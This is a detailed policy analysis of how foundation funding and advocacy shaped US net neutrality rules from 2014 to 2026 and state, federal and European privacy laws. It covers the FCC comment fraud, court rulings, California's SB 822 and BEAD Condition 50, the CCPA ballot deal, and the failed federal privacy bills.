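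Obama had supported net neutrality since his 2008 campaign. In February 2014 more than 100,000 people petitioned the White House for reclassification, and it replied that the FCC was independent. By November Obama was asking for reclassification himself. The midterms explain the timing well, because a president facing a Republican Congress looks for things he can do without it, but they don't explain why he chose this issue. Millions of people had shown that they would welcome action on it, and Ammori and others had arranged meetings between start-ups, advocates and White House staff.

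Republicans in Congress thought Obama's role was improper. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC Democrats caved to Obama on net neutrality rules* (2016) describes a Senate report that accused the White House of overriding the FCC's independence but conceded that the president's staff could lawfully argue for a policy. Anne Flaherty of the Associated Press found that emails released by a House committee did not show obvious impropriety but raised questions about the access Obama's aides had. The FCC's inspector general then reviewed more than 600,000 emails and, according to a summary that Motherboard obtained, found no secret deals, promises or threats.

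This complaint is in tension with the conservative charge that foundations engineered the rules. The more Obama decided the matter himself, the less Ford and Open Society's money can have achieved, unless their grantees persuaded him, which nobody has shown. The funded groups probably made a partial use of Title II likely by the autumn and made full reclassification attractive to a president who was looking for an issue to act on. If Obama had stayed silent, the FCC might well have settled on a hybrid.

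### What the network study measured

Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere*, go further and argue that online mobilisation was decisive. They began with every story in their media database that mentioned net neutrality between January and November 2014. Software followed the links in those stories to find others, repeating the search 15 times until it found almost nothing new. This produced 15,600 stories joined by more than 11,000 links. They treated links as a sign of attention and also counted Twitter shares, clicks and Google searches. They then read the top 30 stories by links, by Twitter shares and by clicks, plus 200 drawn at random from the stories that had links, and classified each as supportive, opposed or neither.

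Supporters won this contest easily. Among the 30 most-linked stories, supportive ones drew 961 links and opposed ones drew 122, a ratio of about eight to one. In the random sample, the ratio was seven to one. Most links to opponents came from critics or neutral reporters. Senator Ted Cruz's tweet calling net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet" drew 58 links, only four of them clearly approving. In September, Battle for the Net was the most-linked site, and Twitter users shared it more often than the next 11 sites combined.

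Faris and colleagues then argue by elimination. Earlier Democratic chairmen had faced the same legal choice and had avoided reclassification or failed at it, and Wheeler's first plan followed their example. They say the only significant new factor between May and November 2014 was mass mobilisation, so it tipped the balance. But the midterm elections were also new in that period. Faris and colleagues describe them as a likely influence on Obama, though they say it is hard to judge from public evidence how much the elections mattered.

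Links show what people who publish online are paying attention to, and can miss a great deal. American Commitment's email drive produced more comments in the second round than everyone else combined, but it barely appears in the link data. The researchers cite this as a reason for caution.

A larger gap for funders is that the study does not separate grant-funded mobilisation from mobilisation that would have happened anyway. The three most-linked items were Oliver's video, Obama's statement and a blog post by Netflix's chief executive. Free Press drew the most links among advocacy groups, and NewsBusters puts Free Press's combined grants from Ford and Open Society at $6.12 million. The links show that a well-funded group was prominent, but not that the FCC would have decided differently without it.

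Ford and Open Society funded both the study's 2015 version, *Score Another One for the Internet*, and Media Cloud, the software platform behind it. They had an interest in hearing that the campaign worked. The counts are probably sound anyway, because the researchers published their data and anyone can repeat the calculations. A sponsor's hopes would be more likely to influence the inference from "supporters dominated the online debate" to "supporters changed the FCC's mind", which is a matter of judgement.

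### Brunner's refusal to compromise

Brunner makes the most specific claim that a funder changed the outcome, and it concerns her own role. Mozilla lobbied hard for its hybrid, and she says the hybrid models gained ground at the White House and then at the FCC. She told Lentz that at one point most of the groups that wanted reclassification "were ready to cave". She thought a hybrid would fail within a few months or years and leave the coalition to start again, so she told the groups to keep fighting for Title II.

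Chris Riley, Mozilla's head of public policy, saw the hybrid differently. He told National Journal that he had always preferred full Title II but wanted to give the FCC a bridge to it, because an all-or-nothing choice polarises people. On his account, the hybrid was one of the steps that persuaded Wheeler, and the coalition benefited from having some groups offer a compromise while others refused it. Foundations funded both sides of this disagreement. Rojc's *Where Do Funders Stand* lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had filed a hybrid plan, among the groups that liberal funders supported. Brunner's note-taking firm, Spitfire Strategies, also worked for Mozilla on its campaign.

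Her story is hard to check because she gives no date for the episode. If the groups wavered in October, her refusal may have kept Title II alive until Obama endorsed it on 10 November. If they wavered after that, Title II no longer depended on her. She recalls having "the President on our side" at the time, which could mean his November statement or only his long-standing support for net neutrality. The activists in Waging Nonviolence's account credit their success to making a single clear demand from the first day, and they don't mention coming close to dropping it.

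Others confirm that Brunner's fund coordinated the campaign, but most of them had ties to the fund or the campaign. New America's *The Women Who Won Net Neutrality* credits Brunner and two colleagues with encouraging a common strategy, and New America's Open Technology Institute was one of her grantees. A statement by campaigners, which Common Dreams (2015) published on the day of the vote, lists the fund among many groups that deserved credit. Brunner's prize for the campaign, described in Benton Foundation's *An Interview with Helen Brunner, Founding Director, Media Democracy Fund*, came from the Council on Foundations, an association of funders. National Journal's reconstruction, which drew on officials and opponents as well as advocates, gives the coordinating role to Ammori and never mentions the fund.

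She misremembered at least one point. She said that Voqal was the only other organisation making direct grants for the campaign, but the Ford Foundation gave $40,000 in July 2014 to promote a film about net neutrality, and in January 2015 it approved the $75,000 for Fight for the Future's charity. This small error makes her own fund look slightly more central than it was.

She is more believable when what she says doesn't flatter her, as when she says that the Washington groups did not want her help or that a funder should not normally overrule its grantees. Her description of what the fund bought and how the nodes worked also fits the other evidence, including a 2016 grant record in which the Hewlett Foundation describes the fund as both making grants and coordinating coalitions. No such evidence supports her claim that the coalition would have settled for less without her. Notes from the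 weekly meetings, or testimony from a group that had wanted to accept the hybrid, could show whether she is right.

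## Why the net neutrality rules fell, and what outlasted them

The FCC voted to repeal the 2015 rules in December 2017, less than a year after Donald Trump became president and his party took control of the commission. A Democratic majority restored them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court blocked the new version before it took effect and then struck it down. Most of the net neutrality protections left in American law are in state statutes, chiefly one that California passed in 2018. Since November 2026, California and the federal government have disagreed about whether the state may still enforce that law against its largest internet providers.

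### Eighteen million fake comments

Before repealing the rules, the FCC received more than 22 million public comments, over five times the 2014 record. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to a 2021 report by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, which Arbel (2021) describes. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments, almost half of the total fakes, as The Republic's *NY AG* recounts.

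The coalition's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to WBFO (2021), James, New York's attorney general, said such firms lured people to websites with free offers, took their identities and made up their responses. Some people whose names appeared on comments they disagreed with wrote to the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, asking him to investigate. James found no evidence that the providers had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they had not broken New York law, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The campaign also paid for half a million letters to Congress.

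Fake comments were also filed in support of net neutrality. About 7.7 million apparently came from a single college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. That is nearly as many fakes as a $4.2 million industry campaign produced.

After this, nobody can treat a raw count of comments as a measure of public opinion. The 2014 total was already weak evidence, and text analysis like the Sunlight Foundation's can identify a form letter but can't show whether the person named on it knows about it. Funders of comment drives are paying for a number that officials now have good reason to discount. In 2014, Wheeler's meetings with start-ups seem to have influenced him more than the comment total did, and meetings are much harder to fake.

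The investigation also complicates the conservative charge that foundations manufactured public demand for net neutrality, because the best-documented case of this in the dispute is the providers' own. Foundation-funded groups did organise comments on a large scale, but people who submit a comment through an advocacy group's form have at least chosen to take part.

### How the courts ended the cycle

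For forty years, a doctrine named after the 1984 Supreme Court case *Chevron* required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court relied on it in its 2005 broadband ruling, and added that the FCC could change the classification if it gave adequate reasons. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, therefore upheld the FCC's 2015 decision to treat broadband as a common-carrier service and, in 2019, its decision to stop doing so.

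In June 2024, two months after the FCC restored the rules, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Providers' associations had challenged the restored rules in several courts, and a judicial panel sent all the cases to the Sixth Circuit. In August that court suspended the rules because the FCC probably needed clear authorisation from Congress to decide such an important question. In January 2025 it struck them down on the simpler ground that the FCC had misread the Act.

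The dispute was over which of two legal definitions fits internet service. A telecommunications service carries information that the user chooses "without change in the form or content", while an information service offers "a capability" for acquiring, storing or retrieving information. The Sixth Circuit held in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that internet providers offer an information service, because their customers can retrieve what websites hold. Free Press (2025), which had joined the case to defend the rules, objects that this reasoning would make telephone service an information service too, since two friends on the phone retrieve information from each other. The judges answered that a thought in someone's mind is not information in the sense that computer data is. Free Press points out that phone calls now also travel as computer data.

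Judicial deference would probably not have kept the 2024 rules alive for long, because Trump returned to office later in January 2025 and chose Brendan Carr, a longtime opponent of the rules, to lead the FCC. *Loper Bright* matters more for future rules. Under *Chevron*, another Democratic majority could have reclassified broadband and expected the courts to defer. Now it would have to convince judges that the Sixth Circuit misread the Act. The change makes it harder to win any rule that rests on a disputed reading of an old statute, but it could also help advocates in other fields. If a court upholds a rule because it reflects the best reading of a statute, the agency's next majority can't undo it just by adopting a different reading.

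Free Press and three other groups decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. Free Press expected to lose and feared that a loss would set a broader precedent against agencies. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued as an appeals judge that the 2015 rules lacked clear authorisation from Congress and violated the First Amendment. Randolph May of the Free State Foundation, which opposes net neutrality regulation, also predicted that the Supreme Court would have rejected the FCC's order, according to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025). The FCC had already deleted the rules from its books in July, without notice or a chance to comment.

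### California's law

When the FCC gave up its authority over broadband, it also lost most of its power to stop states from regulating broadband. The 2017 repeal had included a blanket ban on state rules that conflicted with the FCC's hands-off policy. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the ban because the FCC had not shown any legal authority for it (Jones Day 2019). New America's Open Technology Institute, a grantee of Brunner's fund, was one of dozens of challengers, and it briefed and argued the case, according to its *OTI Statement on Mozilla v. FCC Decision* (2019). Foundations can pay for a lawsuit without the limits that apply to a campaign for a bill, because a lawsuit is not lobbying.

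Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's bill, SB 822. The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned for it, and Barbara van Schewick of Stanford, whose centre had received money from the 2014 campaign pool, made the legal case. The law largely copies the FCC's 2015 rules. In the summer of 2018, while the legislature was considering the bill, Verizon slowed the data connection of Santa Clara County firefighters helping to fight the Mendocino Complex Fire and told them to buy a more expensive plan. The incident helped the bill's supporters, and no funder could have planned it.

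The Justice Department and the providers' trade associations sued to block the law. California held off enforcing it while *Mozilla* was pending. The Justice Department dropped its suit under President Biden, and the providers abandoned theirs after an appeals court refused to block the law. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) sets out the principle that protected the state: an agency can't override state law in an area it has no power to regulate. The providers had fought for a decade to have broadband classified as an information service, and their success left them open to regulation by fifty state legislatures.

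California's net neutrality law changed what companies did. Soon after the state could enforce it, AT&T and Verizon ended exemptions that had kept the use of their own video services from counting toward customers' monthly data limits, according to van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*. The exemptions had given the companies' apps an advantage over competitors'. Van Schewick advocates for the law, but this claim about what the two companies did and when doesn't depend on whether she thinks they should have done it.

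The federal government then found a way around the law that did not depend on FCC authority. In 2021 Congress had created BEAD, a grant programme of about $42 billion to extend broadband to places without it. In November 2025 the agency that runs it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), added Condition 50. A state that takes the money must agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price rules against any provider that receives part of it. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), the promise covers a provider and its affiliates everywhere they offer service in the state, and each state must put the wording into its provider contracts so that providers can enforce it.

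Under this condition, California could not enforce the law for fourteen years against three of its four major home internet providers and two of its three major mobile carriers, by van Schewick's count. The award was $1.42 billion, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Public Knowledge, another grantee of the 2014 pool, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. Van Schewick urged the state to challenge the condition in court before accepting the award, while other advocates urged Governor Gavin Newsom to turn the money down.

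California accepted the award in early November 2026 but objected to the condition. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the state's utilities commission wrote to NTIA that it could not waive duties imposed by state law or bind other state authorities, and that it would sign contracts with providers only once the two sides had settled their disagreements. Federal officials gave the letter little weight, according to Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026).

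SB 822 therefore remains law and still binds companies that take no BEAD money, but whether it binds the biggest providers is in dispute. Until California signs contracts with them, they seem to lack the contractual right that NTIA wants them to have, but the state can't spend the money on building networks until it signs. If it signs on NTIA's terms, the law will stop binding the biggest providers, even though no court or legislature has overturned it. The Markup (2025) reported that a presidential order had told agencies to explore using the same grants against state AI laws.

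### How long each kind of law lasted

Congress, the FCC and California have each had chances to write net neutrality into law, and the results differ sharply.

| Law | How long it lasted | What it took to pass |
|---|---|---|
| FCC rules of 2010 | About three years, until a court struck down the main parts | Three of five commissioners |
| FCC rules of 2015 | Under three years, until the repeal vote | Three of five commissioners |
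| FCC rules of 2024 | Never took effect | Three of five commissioners |
| California's SB 822 (2018) | Eight years so far, with enforcement now in dispute | Both houses of the legislature and the governor |
| Federal net neutrality statute | None has passed | Both houses of Congress and the president |

These are a few cases on one issue, which divides the two parties on the FCC more sharply than most of the agency's work. Rules on less partisan subjects may last much longer. California is also among the friendliest states for this kind of law, so its experience is weak evidence of what a campaign could win elsewhere.

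A federal statute would be the most durable protection for net neutrality, because federal law is hard to change. The Sixth Circuit decided a 2025 case on definitions that Congress wrote in 1996, before most Americans had used the internet, and neither side has managed to change them since. The same difficulty has kept a net neutrality statute from passing. Several bills introduced in 2019 and 2020 would have written basic net neutrality requirements into the Communications Act without letting the FCC treat providers as common carriers. Others, introduced up to 2022, would have made broadband a common-carrier service. None became law. The two kinds of bill differed much as Mozilla's hybrid plan and full Title II did in 2014, and there is no evidence that either kind was close to passing both houses.

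Brunner had urged her allies to hold out for full Title II, fearing that a hybrid would be struck down or repealed and they would have to start again. The FCC repealed full Title II within three years, and they had to start again anyway. The 2017 majority would almost certainly have repealed a hybrid too, so refusing one probably didn't hurt the coalition, but it didn't make the rules last as she had wanted.

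An agency rule also costs funders more than the campaign to win it. The Media Democracy Fund and Voqal put about $6 million into winning the 2015 rules. Advocates then had to oppose the repeal at the FCC, sue over it, press for the rules' return and defend them in the Sixth Circuit. A funder comparing a rule with a statute should count the cost of all that work, and should expect to pay for more whenever a new president takes office. Each reversal at the FCC since 2015 followed a change of president, which fits the lobbying research better than it fits Brunner's belief that patient funding produces lasting change.

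A state statute is easier to keep, because a new FCC majority cannot repeal it with three votes. But the lobbying rules require supporters of a bill like SB 822 to find other money for part of the work. And as Condition 50 shows, a statute that survives in court can still lose its force when the federal government offers a state enough money.

### What a short-lived rule leaves behind

The 2015 net neutrality rules lasted three years, but winning them may still have been worthwhile. They gave states a text to copy, and California passed its version within a year of the repeal. Without them, Wiener and his allies would have had to work out the details from scratch and persuade legislators that an untested law was safe. The 2015 campaign may therefore deserve some credit for California's law, which has lasted almost three times as long as the federal rules.

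The threat that rules might return could also restrain companies. After the 2019 ruling, Wetmachine, a blog by a net neutrality advocate, argued that legal uncertainty would probably prevent the worst abuses for the time being, though providers were already testing the limits. Critics of regulation explain any good behaviour more simply, saying that providers never had much reason to block or slow websites. A few quiet years without rules would fit both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

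AT&T's and Verizon's data caps offer a better test, because the companies changed course when the law changed. After the repeal, they were exempting their own apps from the caps despite years of public campaigning for equal treatment, and they stopped when California could punish them for it. This suggests that enforcement had more effect than public expectations, at least on a practice that few customers would notice or resent. Expectations may matter more for blocking a popular website, which would cause an outcry with or without a rule. Condition 50 may provide another test. If California stops enforcing its law and the exemptions return, the law had prevented them.

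## Where privacy laws came from, and who paid

California's net neutrality law outlasted the federal rules it copied, and the state has led on privacy too. In 2018 it passed the country's first broad consumer privacy law, after a property developer spent more than $3 million of his own money on a campaign to force the legislature to act. No foundation paid for his campaign. Four years later, foundation-funded groups helped negotiate a federal privacy bill, which got further than any before it but did not become law.

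These fights took place mostly in legislatures and on ballots, so they also test whether the limits on lobbying steer foundation money away from statutes.

### What would count as a strong law

Ozer's history of American privacy law suggests judging the results by whether a law goes beyond notice and choice. A substantive law limits what data a company may collect or what it may do with the data, regardless of what the customer has agreed to.

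Ozer's model of a substantive law is the right to privacy that Californians added to their constitution in November 1972, with 62.9 percent of the vote. It covers businesses as well as government, and it originally required anyone who invaded a person's privacy to show a compelling need. The state's supreme court weakened it in 1994 by requiring plaintiffs to prove much more. A federal advisory committee discussed limits on collecting personal information in 1972 and 1973, but settled for rules on handling records openly and fairly. Congress applied a version of those rules to federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974 but left companies to a later commission, which in 1977 proposed little beyond notice and self-regulation.

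One foundation had a small part in this turn, decades before funders took up internet law, by paying for the scholar Alan Westin's work on *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). Westin accepted that organisations would collect data widely and proposed procedural safeguards. The foundation's president dismissed critics as "doomsday prophets" in the foreword. Ozer counts the book among the main influences on what followed, but also blames the politics of crime and civil rights, so the grant was at most one cause among several.

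Ozer's standard concerns what a law forbids, but enforcement matters too. A firm limit that nobody enforces can protect people less than a modest rule enforced through lawsuits.

| Law | What set it off | Who paid for the advocacy | Does it limit collection? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's consumer acts (2018, 2020) | A ballot measure | Alastair Mactaggart | Weakly | State officials; individuals after a data breach |
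| Illinois's biometric law (2008) | A company's bankruptcy | ACLU of Illinois | Only by requiring written consent | Anyone affected |
| CalECPA (2015) | An outdated federal law | ACLU and allies | Yes, for government | Courts |
| Federal privacy bill (2022) | A deal between party leaders | Groups with foundation and company money | Yes, but it never passed | Regulators and individuals |
| Europe's GDPR (2016) | An official overhaul of older rules | Foundations and small donors | Yes | National regulators and courts |

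### A ballot threat in California

Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy San Francisco developer, had the idea for a privacy law in 2015, according to Packet Storm's *The Fight Over The Fight For California's Privacy Future*. He recruited Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst, and his neighbour Rick Arney. None of the three had a background in data privacy. California lets sponsors put a proposed law directly to voters if they gather enough signatures, and Mactaggart paid to gather them. AdExchanger's *The privacy advocate that brought you the CCPA* puts his spending at more than $3 million. Chamber Business News' *The initiative standoff*, a hostile commentary from the business side, puts it at $3.5 million.

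His timing was good, since in the spring of 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The measure became eligible for the November ballot on 25 June, and its sponsors had until 28 June to withdraw it (California Secretary of State, 2018). Bob Hertzberg, a state senator, recalled that his objective was "to get the damn thing off the ballot".

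Legislators offered the sponsors a bill, AB 375, in exchange for withdrawing their ballot initiative. The sponsors would withdraw it only if both houses passed the bill and the governor signed it in time, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). It became the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which lets people find out what a business holds about them, tell it to stop selling that information, and ask it to delete what they have provided. People can sue only if a breach exposes their unencrypted data.

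Companies opposed the bill but preferred it to the ballot measure, as Morain (2018) reported in *Privacy deal comes together*. The measure would have let people sue over more kinds of violation, and the legislature could have amended it only with a 70 percent vote in each house and only in ways that furthered its purpose. A simple majority can amend an ordinary statute.

Some invented figures show how the threat worked. Suppose the ballot measure would cost a company $100 million and the statute $60 million. If the company thinks the measure has an even chance of passing, fighting it has an expected cost of $50 million, less than the statute would cost. But if the company also has to pay $15 million toward the campaign against the measure, the expected cost rises to $65 million and the statute becomes the better deal. The statute is more attractive still if the company expects to weaken it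 before it takes effect, and the CCPA did not take effect until 2020.

The sponsors accepted a weaker law that was certain to pass instead of campaigning against some of the world's richest companies for a stricter one that might have failed. Legislators kept control of the text. Jay Obernolte, a Republican assembly member, argued that the legislature could balance privacy and commerce better than an initiative could, according to CapRadio's *How one California voter conquered the trillion dollar tech industry* (2018). But the sponsors lost their leverage on 28 June, because they could not put the measure back on the ballot.

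This is stronger evidence that money changed a law than anything in the net neutrality record. Legislators who had shown little interest in such a law passed one within days, with no election or court ruling in between. The Cambridge Analytica scandal surely improved the measure's chances, but people in every state heard about it, and no other state passed a broad privacy law until 2021. The campaign also counts against Helen Brunner's belief in patient funding, since three newcomers got the law passed in about three years.

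Foundations could not easily have copied Mactaggart, because ballot campaigns count as lobbying and only about half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot.

### Mactaggart's second measure

The legislature soon began amending the CCPA, as the law's sponsors had expected, according to IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*. Mactaggart complained that advertising and technology lobbyists had "explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA". In September 2019 he announced another ballot measure, which would create new rights over sensitive information such as health, race and precise location, and raise fines for violations involving children, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Drafter of CCPA Ballot Initiative Filing New Privacy Proposal*.

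He needed 623,212 signatures, and this time he did not give up the measure in exchange for a deal. Proposition 24 passed in November 2020 with about 56 percent of the vote. It created a state privacy agency that officials expected to cost about $10 million a year, according to the California Secretary of State. The legislature can amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose, which protects it from the kind of weakening that followed the 2018 deal.

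Some of Mactaggart's former allies opposed him. ESP Coalition's *MacTaggart Pushes CCPA Initiative With Former Allies Against Him* (2020) reports that groups including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the measure undermined privacy. They objected that people would still have to opt out of data sales one company at a time, and that companies could still charge more to customers who opted out. KQED noted that the measure also raised one of the size thresholds for coverage, to buying or selling the data of 100,000 customers a year.

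The first objection is close to Ozer's argument because Ozer founded the technology programme at the ACLU of Northern California. Ozer argues that the CCPA places few substantive limits on data collection. Proposition 24 added some, but left most of the burden of protecting privacy on individuals.

Mactaggart called the attacks "somewhat unexpected". He paid for everything himself, so he could move quickly without the groups' agreement, while Brunner's coalition had to keep dozens of organisations behind one demand. But his self-funding also left the people who had worked on privacy for decades with little power over the text.

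### Two laws that established groups won

The ACLU led the campaigns for two narrower state laws, one in Illinois and one in California. It has permanent staff, a large membership and a 501(c)(4) arm for lobbying.

The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, prompted Illinois to pass the Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. People feared that the company's creditors would sell the fingerprint records, and the ACLU of Illinois championed the bill. The act requires a company that wants someone's fingerprint or face scan to first explain why in writing and get written consent, and it bans the company from selling the data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue it for a fixed sum without proving a financial loss.

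The law is a strict form of notice and choice, which would rate poorly by Ozer's standard, but the right to sue has made it powerful. The Verge's *America desperately needs new privacy laws* (2026) credits it with enabling lawsuits against Meta and others, and Facebook settled one for hundreds of millions of dollars. Texas soon passed a similar law but left enforcement to its attorney general, who brought no case under it for more than a decade.

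The Illinois campaigners also acted early, in 2008, when few technology companies were scanning faces and so few had reason to fight the bill. Once the lawsuits arrived, companies pressed for changes for years, and in 2024 the legislature reduced the damages they can owe. Brunner would say this is the reason to have permanent staff, who can have a bill ready before opponents notice the issue.

The California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA) of 2015 requires police and other public bodies to get a warrant before they search someone's device or make a company hand over emails, text messages or location records. The law also covers what people type into AI systems, according to *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, published by the teachers' union AFT. CalECPA's supporters wanted to fill a gap left by Congress, which has not meaningfully updated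 the federal law on the subject since passing it in 1986.

CalECPA sets a real limit because the police cannot get around it by posting a notice. Ozer, who led the campaign for it and so is not a neutral judge, cites it as an important state law. Large technology companies also supported the bill, which restrained the government rather than them and spared them from handing over customers' data without a judge's approval. Advocates therefore had an easier fight than they would have had over a law on what those companies collect for themselves.

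Neither law had a single large funder like Mactaggart. ACLU affiliates rely on dues, gifts and grants, so foundations can claim only some indirect credit, for helping to keep the staff in place.

### A federal bill with grantees at the table

In 2022 leaders of both parties in Congress put forward the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), and in July the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. Companies, civil rights groups, consumer groups and privacy groups took part in the negotiations, according to *The State of Privacy* (2025), a report by U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington charity that has worked on privacy since 1994.

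The bill's central idea was data minimisation. A company could collect and use personal data only as needed to provide what the customer had asked for, or for a purpose on a fixed list. The ACLU (2022) called this one of the bill's most notable advances, because notice and consent relies on privacy policies that people lack the time and expertise to read. The bill barred companies from using personal data to discriminate, a priority for the civil rights groups that had published joint principles on big data in 2014. It also let individuals sue. By Ozer's standard, it was far stronger than the CCPA.

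The bill drew support from unlikely partners. In September 2022 R Street, a free-market think tank, briefed congressional staff on it together with Public Knowledge and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as R Street's *Readout from a Congressional Data Privacy and Security Briefing* describes. EPIC, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology were among the groups that asked House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a vote, according to The Nexus of Privacy, an activist newsletter. The newsletter's author was less keen because he or she thought the committee's changes had weakened the bill.

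The main obstacle was that the bill would have preempted most state privacy laws, including much of California's. Proposition 24 had stopped the state legislature from weakening California's law, but Congress could still override it. The agency that Proposition 24 created opposed the bill, and Pelosi, a Californian, never brought it to the floor. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2026) adds that industry lobbying sharpened the disagreements over preemption and the right to sue. Mactaggart's success in California probably helped to defeat a federal bill with firmer limits than those he had won there.

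A 2024 successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, had Cantwell's backing but never reached a vote of the full House committee. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund blame a disagreement over its anti-discrimination provisions. A lack of public support does not explain these failures. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025) cites polling in which 72 percent of Republicans and 79 percent of Democrats supported limiting companies to the data they need to provide their service.

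Several of the groups that worked on the 2022 bill had received foundation money for earlier campaigns, so the tax rules did not stop grantees from working on legislation. Mactaggart's campaign suggests that the rules matter more for ballot initiatives. A charity can usually pay a few lawyers to negotiate a bill's wording without exceeding its lobbying cap, but signature drives and ballot campaigns cost millions, which few charities can spend within the cap.

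### What Waldman found

The law professor Ari Waldman (2025) asks in *Civil Society and the Crisis of Privacy Law* why the advocates negotiated the bill they did, drawing on interviews with key players, public reports and previously undisclosed documents. He argues that existing law and the way Congress makes privacy policy narrowed what the nonprofit groups thought they could propose and what kind of expertise they brought. The result was a bill ill-suited to the privacy problems of artificial intelligence.

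Data minimisation governs what a company takes from a person in order to serve that person. An AI system can infer that someone is pregnant or in debt from patterns in other people's data, so the person may have handed over nothing that the rule would have stopped. The bill's ban on discrimination, however, applied to how companies treated people, and could have covered an AI system's decisions regardless of whose data had trained it. Congress never passed the bill, so we don't know how well this would have worked.

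A participant in the discussions, who posts as thenexusofprivacy, called Waldman's account "extremely accurate". Interviews with insiders are good evidence of why advocates made their choices, but weaker evidence of whether a bolder proposal would have won more, since everyone interviewed went through the same negotiation. Waldman's explanation also differs from the view that funders decide which harms get attention. If he is right, groups with different donors but the same role in the negotiation would have ended up with a similar bill.

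### Europe's law and Schrems's lawsuits

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012 to replace a directive from 1995, so campaigners did not have to persuade anyone to start work on a new law. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups that depends heavily on foundation grants, tried to keep the text strong as it went through the European Parliament, while companies lobbied hard to loosen it. In 2013 campaigners including Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, published comparisons showing that members of the Parliament had copied amendments word for word from industry papers.

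The final text meets Ozer's standard on paper, because a company needs a legal reason to use personal data and may collect no more than its purpose requires. But consent is one of the permitted reasons, and the pop-ups Europeans now click through show how easily a substantive law can revert to notice and choice. It is unclear how much credit EDRi deserves, because the Commission and many national regulators already wanted a strict law, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance came during the negotiations.

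The European rulings against data transfers to the United States are easier to trace to one person, Max Schrems. He complained that Facebook was sending his data there, where intelligence agencies could get at it. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed such transfers, and in 2020 it struck down the replacement. Each time, the European Commission negotiated a new agreement and the transfers continued. Small donations paid for much of Schrems's early work, and he later founded noyb, an organisation that brings privacy complaints across Europe.

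The GDPR has applied since 2018, longer than any of the FCC's net neutrality rules lasted. But it is not secure either, since the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it in late 2025.

### Where state privacy law stands in 2026

After California's 2018 act, technology companies both resisted privacy bills in other states and offered their own. Microsoft and Amazon led the lobbying over a bill in Washington state in 2019, and Amazon's spending there rose more than sixfold in a year, to $2.3 million, according to Zeng and colleagues. That bill failed, but it became the basis for Virginia's 2021 law, whose sponsor received the bill from an Amazon lobbyist. Virginia's law lets companies collect what they like as long as they disclose it, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Lobbyists then urged other states to copy it. Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield, who had sponsored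 a stronger bill, said everyone told him to follow Virginia and "no one could explain why".

Foundation money also went to this side, and having a foundation among its donors can make a group look more independent than it is. When Virginia's bill came before a Senate committee, its sponsor introduced an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum as someone with no position to advance. The sponsor mentioned the forum's grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and "some corporate funding", but not that Amazon had referred him to the forum. Lee (2022), testifying to Congress for the forum, said its supporters included leading foundations and more than 200 companies and law firms. The forum did not simply repeat what companies wanted, though, since it rated the federal bill above five state laws.

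In January 2025, EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 states with broad consumer privacy laws. None got an A, and nine, including Virginia, got an F. California got the highest grade, a B+. Maryland came second with a B-, after passing a law in 2024 that limits data collection and bans the sale of sensitive data. Both groups campaign for stricter laws, and Reset Tech Action, an advocacy organisation, helped to pay for the scorecard. Laws score higher if they require data minimisation and give people the right to sue, so the grades are based on roughly the criteria Ozer would use. A state with an F may still give its residents useful rights to see and delete their data.

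State legislatures passed no new broad privacy laws in 2025, according to Smith Anderson's *Data Privacy in 2026* (2026). Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed such laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies. Louisiana's law follows much of the model other states use, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). Vermont's goes further and takes effect in 2028. The scorecard predates all four laws.

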